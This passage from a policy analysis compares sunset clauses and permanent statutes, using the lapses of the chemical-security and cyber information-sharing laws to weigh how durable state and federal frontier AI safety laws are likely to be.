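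Inspections, enforcement and watchlist checks stopped at once. Companies can't do the checks themselves because they have no access to the list. The checks had covered about 500,000 people and cost roughly $500,000 a year. Almost three months after the lapse, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had run the programme, argued for renewal in an opinion piece. It wrote that more than 25,000 people who would have been checked under the old rules had by then gone unvetted.

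The agency is permanent, so its chemical security staff could go on offering free advice and voluntary site assessments, but they could no longer require anyone to accept them. The agency had 214 people on this work in fiscal year 2024. Only 52 remained after the staff cuts of 2025, and the agency cut back the assessments too. Nobody has measured whether the sites are less secure. Officials told GAO that they had not studied this, and the old inspection data are no longer readily accessible.

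### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 demands much less of companies. It encourages them to share signs of hacking with each other and the government, and protects those that do from lawsuits and antitrust claims. Some members of Congress worried about people's privacy, and Lawfare (2025) explains that such concerns led Congress to limit the act to ten years.

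When the ten years ran out, industry and the Trump administration wanted a renewal. Axios' *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink* (2025) reported that congressional aides from both parties blamed Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include limits on the cybersecurity agency, whose past work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech.

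| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law lapsed during a government shutdown, until a deal to reopen the government revived it |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed for a few days, until Trump signed a renewal on 3 February |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended it in time, as part of a stopgap spending bill |
| 11 December 2026 | The next deadline; the House's defence bill would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate's would not |

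The first lapse seems to have done little harm. About a month into it, a senior official at the agency said that information sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The official had reason to sound reassuring, but sharing may also have held up because companies expected the law to return. It did, and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Chemical companies got no such renewal.

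The sunset was also supposed to make Congress revise the law, but so far it hasn't. The act doesn't mention AI, and its definitions leave out the control systems that run pipelines and dams. Yet the February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). The House's defence bill would update some definitions, and 35 business groups wrote in November to support it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that a possible change of committee leaders in 2027 could alter the law's prospects.

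### Why renewal takes more support than survival

Opponents of a permanent law have to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to get a renewal through those same steps, and opponents can end the law by blocking a single renewal.

A sunset clause can end even a popular law, because supporters have to pass a new bill each time the law is due to expire. Suppose that a bill has to clear four independent stages: the House, a Senate committee, the full Senate and the president. If supporters of a safety law have a 90% chance at each stage and opponents seeking repeal have a 50% chance, a renewal succeeds about 66% of the time and a repeal about 6% of the time. After three rounds, a permanent law has an 82% chance of still being in force, while a law with a sunset clause has a 28% chance of having been renewed on time every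 time. These numbers are invented, and Congress can renew a law late.

Passive approval is often enough to keep a permanent law alive, but not to renew one that is about to expire. Hundreds of members of Congress voted for CFATS, but Senate leaders didn't think it worth several days of floor time. A sunset clause also removes the inertia that seems to preserve most policies once the public has lost interest, and it lets anyone who can block renewal demand something in return. In the two disputes, Paul's main demands concerned how Congress scores new bills and how an agency had treated online speech, neither of which was the purpose of the expiring law.

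Drafters who have to accept a sunset clause can soften its effect by letting existing arrangements continue for a time after the law expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, expired on 12 June 2026. But Congress had allowed surveillance to continue under any court certification already in force, and the current one runs until March 2027 (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). An AI law could similarly keep each developer's published safety plan binding for a year after the law expired. This would still carry some legal risk. Senator Chuck Grassley warned that the provision continuing surveillance would be fought over in court.

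Drafters can also give companies a reason to want the law renewed. The business groups campaigning to renew the 2015 cyber law would lose their protection from lawsuits without it. A frontier AI law that contains only duties gives companies no such reason. The federal AI draft of June 2026 paired its duties with a freeze on state laws, and both would have expired together, so companies that wanted to keep the freeze would have had to ask for the duties as well. Industry support doesn't guarantee renewal, though, since both expired security laws had it.

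### When the money expires

Fees spare an agency annual budget fights only if its power to charge them is permanent. The Environmental Protection Agency's authority to collect fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, expires even though the law itself does not. Shortly before that authority was due to end on 30 September 2026, Congress extended it only to 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

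Chemical manufacturers have used the deadline to seek changes to the law. Their trade group SOCMA called the renewal a "rare opportunity" in *TSCA Section 5 Reform Critical to American Manufacturing* (2026) and said that extending the fees without other reforms would waste it. The American Chemistry Council (2026) welcomed a Senate bill that would both renew the fees and change how the agency reviews new chemicals. The New York and Illinois AI laws avoid this problem because their charges on developers have no end date.

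### Three matching laws or one federal law

Similar laws in several states can have much of the effect of a national law. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, describes the California and New York acts as "beginning to function as a de facto national standard". Illinois has since passed a third, so if one state repealed its act, developers would still face nearly all the same requirements.

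Copying may preserve the rules even if the state laws are lost. CSIS found that the June draft in Congress built its safety duties around the same core as the state laws it would have frozen. If Congress wants a single national law, it now has a tested text that the largest developers already follow. But copying also spreads any mistake in the template, such as a badly chosen computing threshold, to every law that copies it.

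Under a federal floor, developers would have to follow both federal and state rules, but state attorneys general could still enforce their own laws if a new administration stopped enforcing the federal one. Under a ceiling, regulation would depend on one statute and one agency. State laws would generally become enforceable again if Congress repealed the ceiling or let it expire, but by then the states might have closed their AI offices and lost the staff who understood the reports. The argument for a ceiling is mainly that it would make a law easier to pass, because uniform rules are what companies most want in exchange for accepting federal duties.

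### Do weaker laws last longer?

CSIS compared six state frontier AI bills and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Bills also tended to lose their most disputed provisions as they were amended. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements.

A law modelled on industry practice copies the weaknesses of that practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, another group that rates developers, gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Those grades may be out of date, and a legal duty to keep even a modest promise is worth something. But the state laws leave the hardest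 decision, whether to release a model, to the developer. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026, but no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have chosen differently.

This evidence concerns which bills pass, not how long they last as laws. The two expired security laws suggest that mildness offers little protection against a sunset clause. CFATS brought inspections and enforcement orders, while the 2015 cyber law is voluntary, and both lapsed. Mildness probably helps a permanent law more, because companies that find a law cheap to follow have less reason to pay for a repeal campaign. Making a law permanent may therefore do more for its survival than making it mild, although permanence can lose a bill votes.

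### First step or substitute?

Supporters of a modest law often hope to strengthen it later, and cybersecurity offers them some encouragement. In 2015 Congress deliberately made information sharing voluntary. Seven years later it passed a second law, which works alongside the first and requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the government wanted a more complete picture of attacks. Congress might have passed the second law anyway as attacks grew worse, so this sequence doesn't prove that the first law led to it.

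AI laws have developed similarly in one respect. MultiState points out that Illinois took the California and New York template and added a third-party audit. Legislators who start from an existing law have to defend only what they add.

Another reason to start small, according to Leicht, is that an ambitious bill can fail and leave its opponents better organised. California's SB 1047 united critics in universities and industry, and Leicht expected them to fight the next bill more effectively. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because three states have since passed frontier laws. But all three laws are much milder than SB 1047, so they may have passed because they started small, as he advised.

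There is also evidence that a modest law can take the place of a stronger one. After California settled on disclosure in SB 53, New York's act moved quickly towards the same terms and lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, which CSIS suggests was a "lock-in effect". When OpenAI later opposed stricter evaluations in Massachusetts, it pointed to Illinois's audits as the model to follow. Chemical security went further, because the stronger rules, CFATS, were already in force. Paul cited overlapping federal programmes as a reason not to keep them, and what remains is mostly a voluntary advice scheme.

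The evidence fits both views because both sides can use an existing law in their arguments. Advocates can present the next duty as a small addition, and companies can say that the law has already dealt with the problem. Illinois's audits count against a strict version of the lock-in theory. The Massachusetts proposal will be a further test, and if it becomes law, two states in a row will have gone beyond the template.

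### The case against making AI rules hard to change

Entrenching a law is dangerous if its rules are wrong, and rules about AI go out of date quickly. The computing threshold in the state laws could easily become outdated. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the threshold by May 2026, and that around 15 more had used at least a tenth of the computing needed to reach it. Developers often keep their computing use secret, so the true count may be higher. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might become just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

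New York nearly wrote a passing concern into its RAISE Act. An early version singled out models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had caused alarm in January 2025. Legislators dropped the clause from the final text. If it had stayed, developers could have avoided it by making small, powerful models some other way.

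The groups that defend a law may also defend its flaws. Suppose regulators learn to monitor AI systems continuously and no longer need a yearly audit. Firms that earn their living from the audit would have good reason to oppose ending it, and so might developers that had built their compliance departments around it. The accounting firms that protected Sarbanes-Oxley's audits were defending their fees, whether or not each audit was worth the cost.

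Durable laws also raise a democratic objection. A legislature can't legally stop its successors from repealing an ordinary statute, but it can make repeal very hard. Narrowly approved ballot measures often stay in force for decades, partly because nobody reopens the question, so today's voters live under choices they might not make themselves. A sunset clause at least requires each new majority to decide whether to keep the law.

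The sunset clause on CFATS let one senator's objection end the programme, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to keep it. A sunset clause favours people who would rather have no rules, while a permanent law favours people who like the existing ones. The better default depends on whether losing useful rules or keeping outdated ones would be worse. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that preventive rules are most valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, though they require legislators to predict the harm and can easily reach too far. For catastrophic risks, a year without any rules could do far more damage than a year with outdated ones.

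Legislators can also make the duties permanent but the details easy to change. The European Union's AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's computing threshold. Under an earlier version of California's SB 53, the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but only the legislature could have extended the law to them. The European method is faster but less democratic. Letting officials update a law is also risky, because an official who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too. A law could let the agency cover more models on its own but require a legislative vote to exempt any.

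Scheduled review is the closest substitute for a sunset clause. California's yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are one example, and the law stays in force whether or not legislators act on them. Legislators may well ignore the recommendations, given that Congress has so far failed to revise the 2015 cyber law even with an expiry date. A stronger version would guarantee a floor vote on the recommendations by a fixed date, with the existing rules continuing if the vote failed. Congress could also make the safety duties permanent and reserve the sunset for whatever companies want most, such as a limit on state laws. Companies, which have lobbyists, would then have to campaign for renewal.
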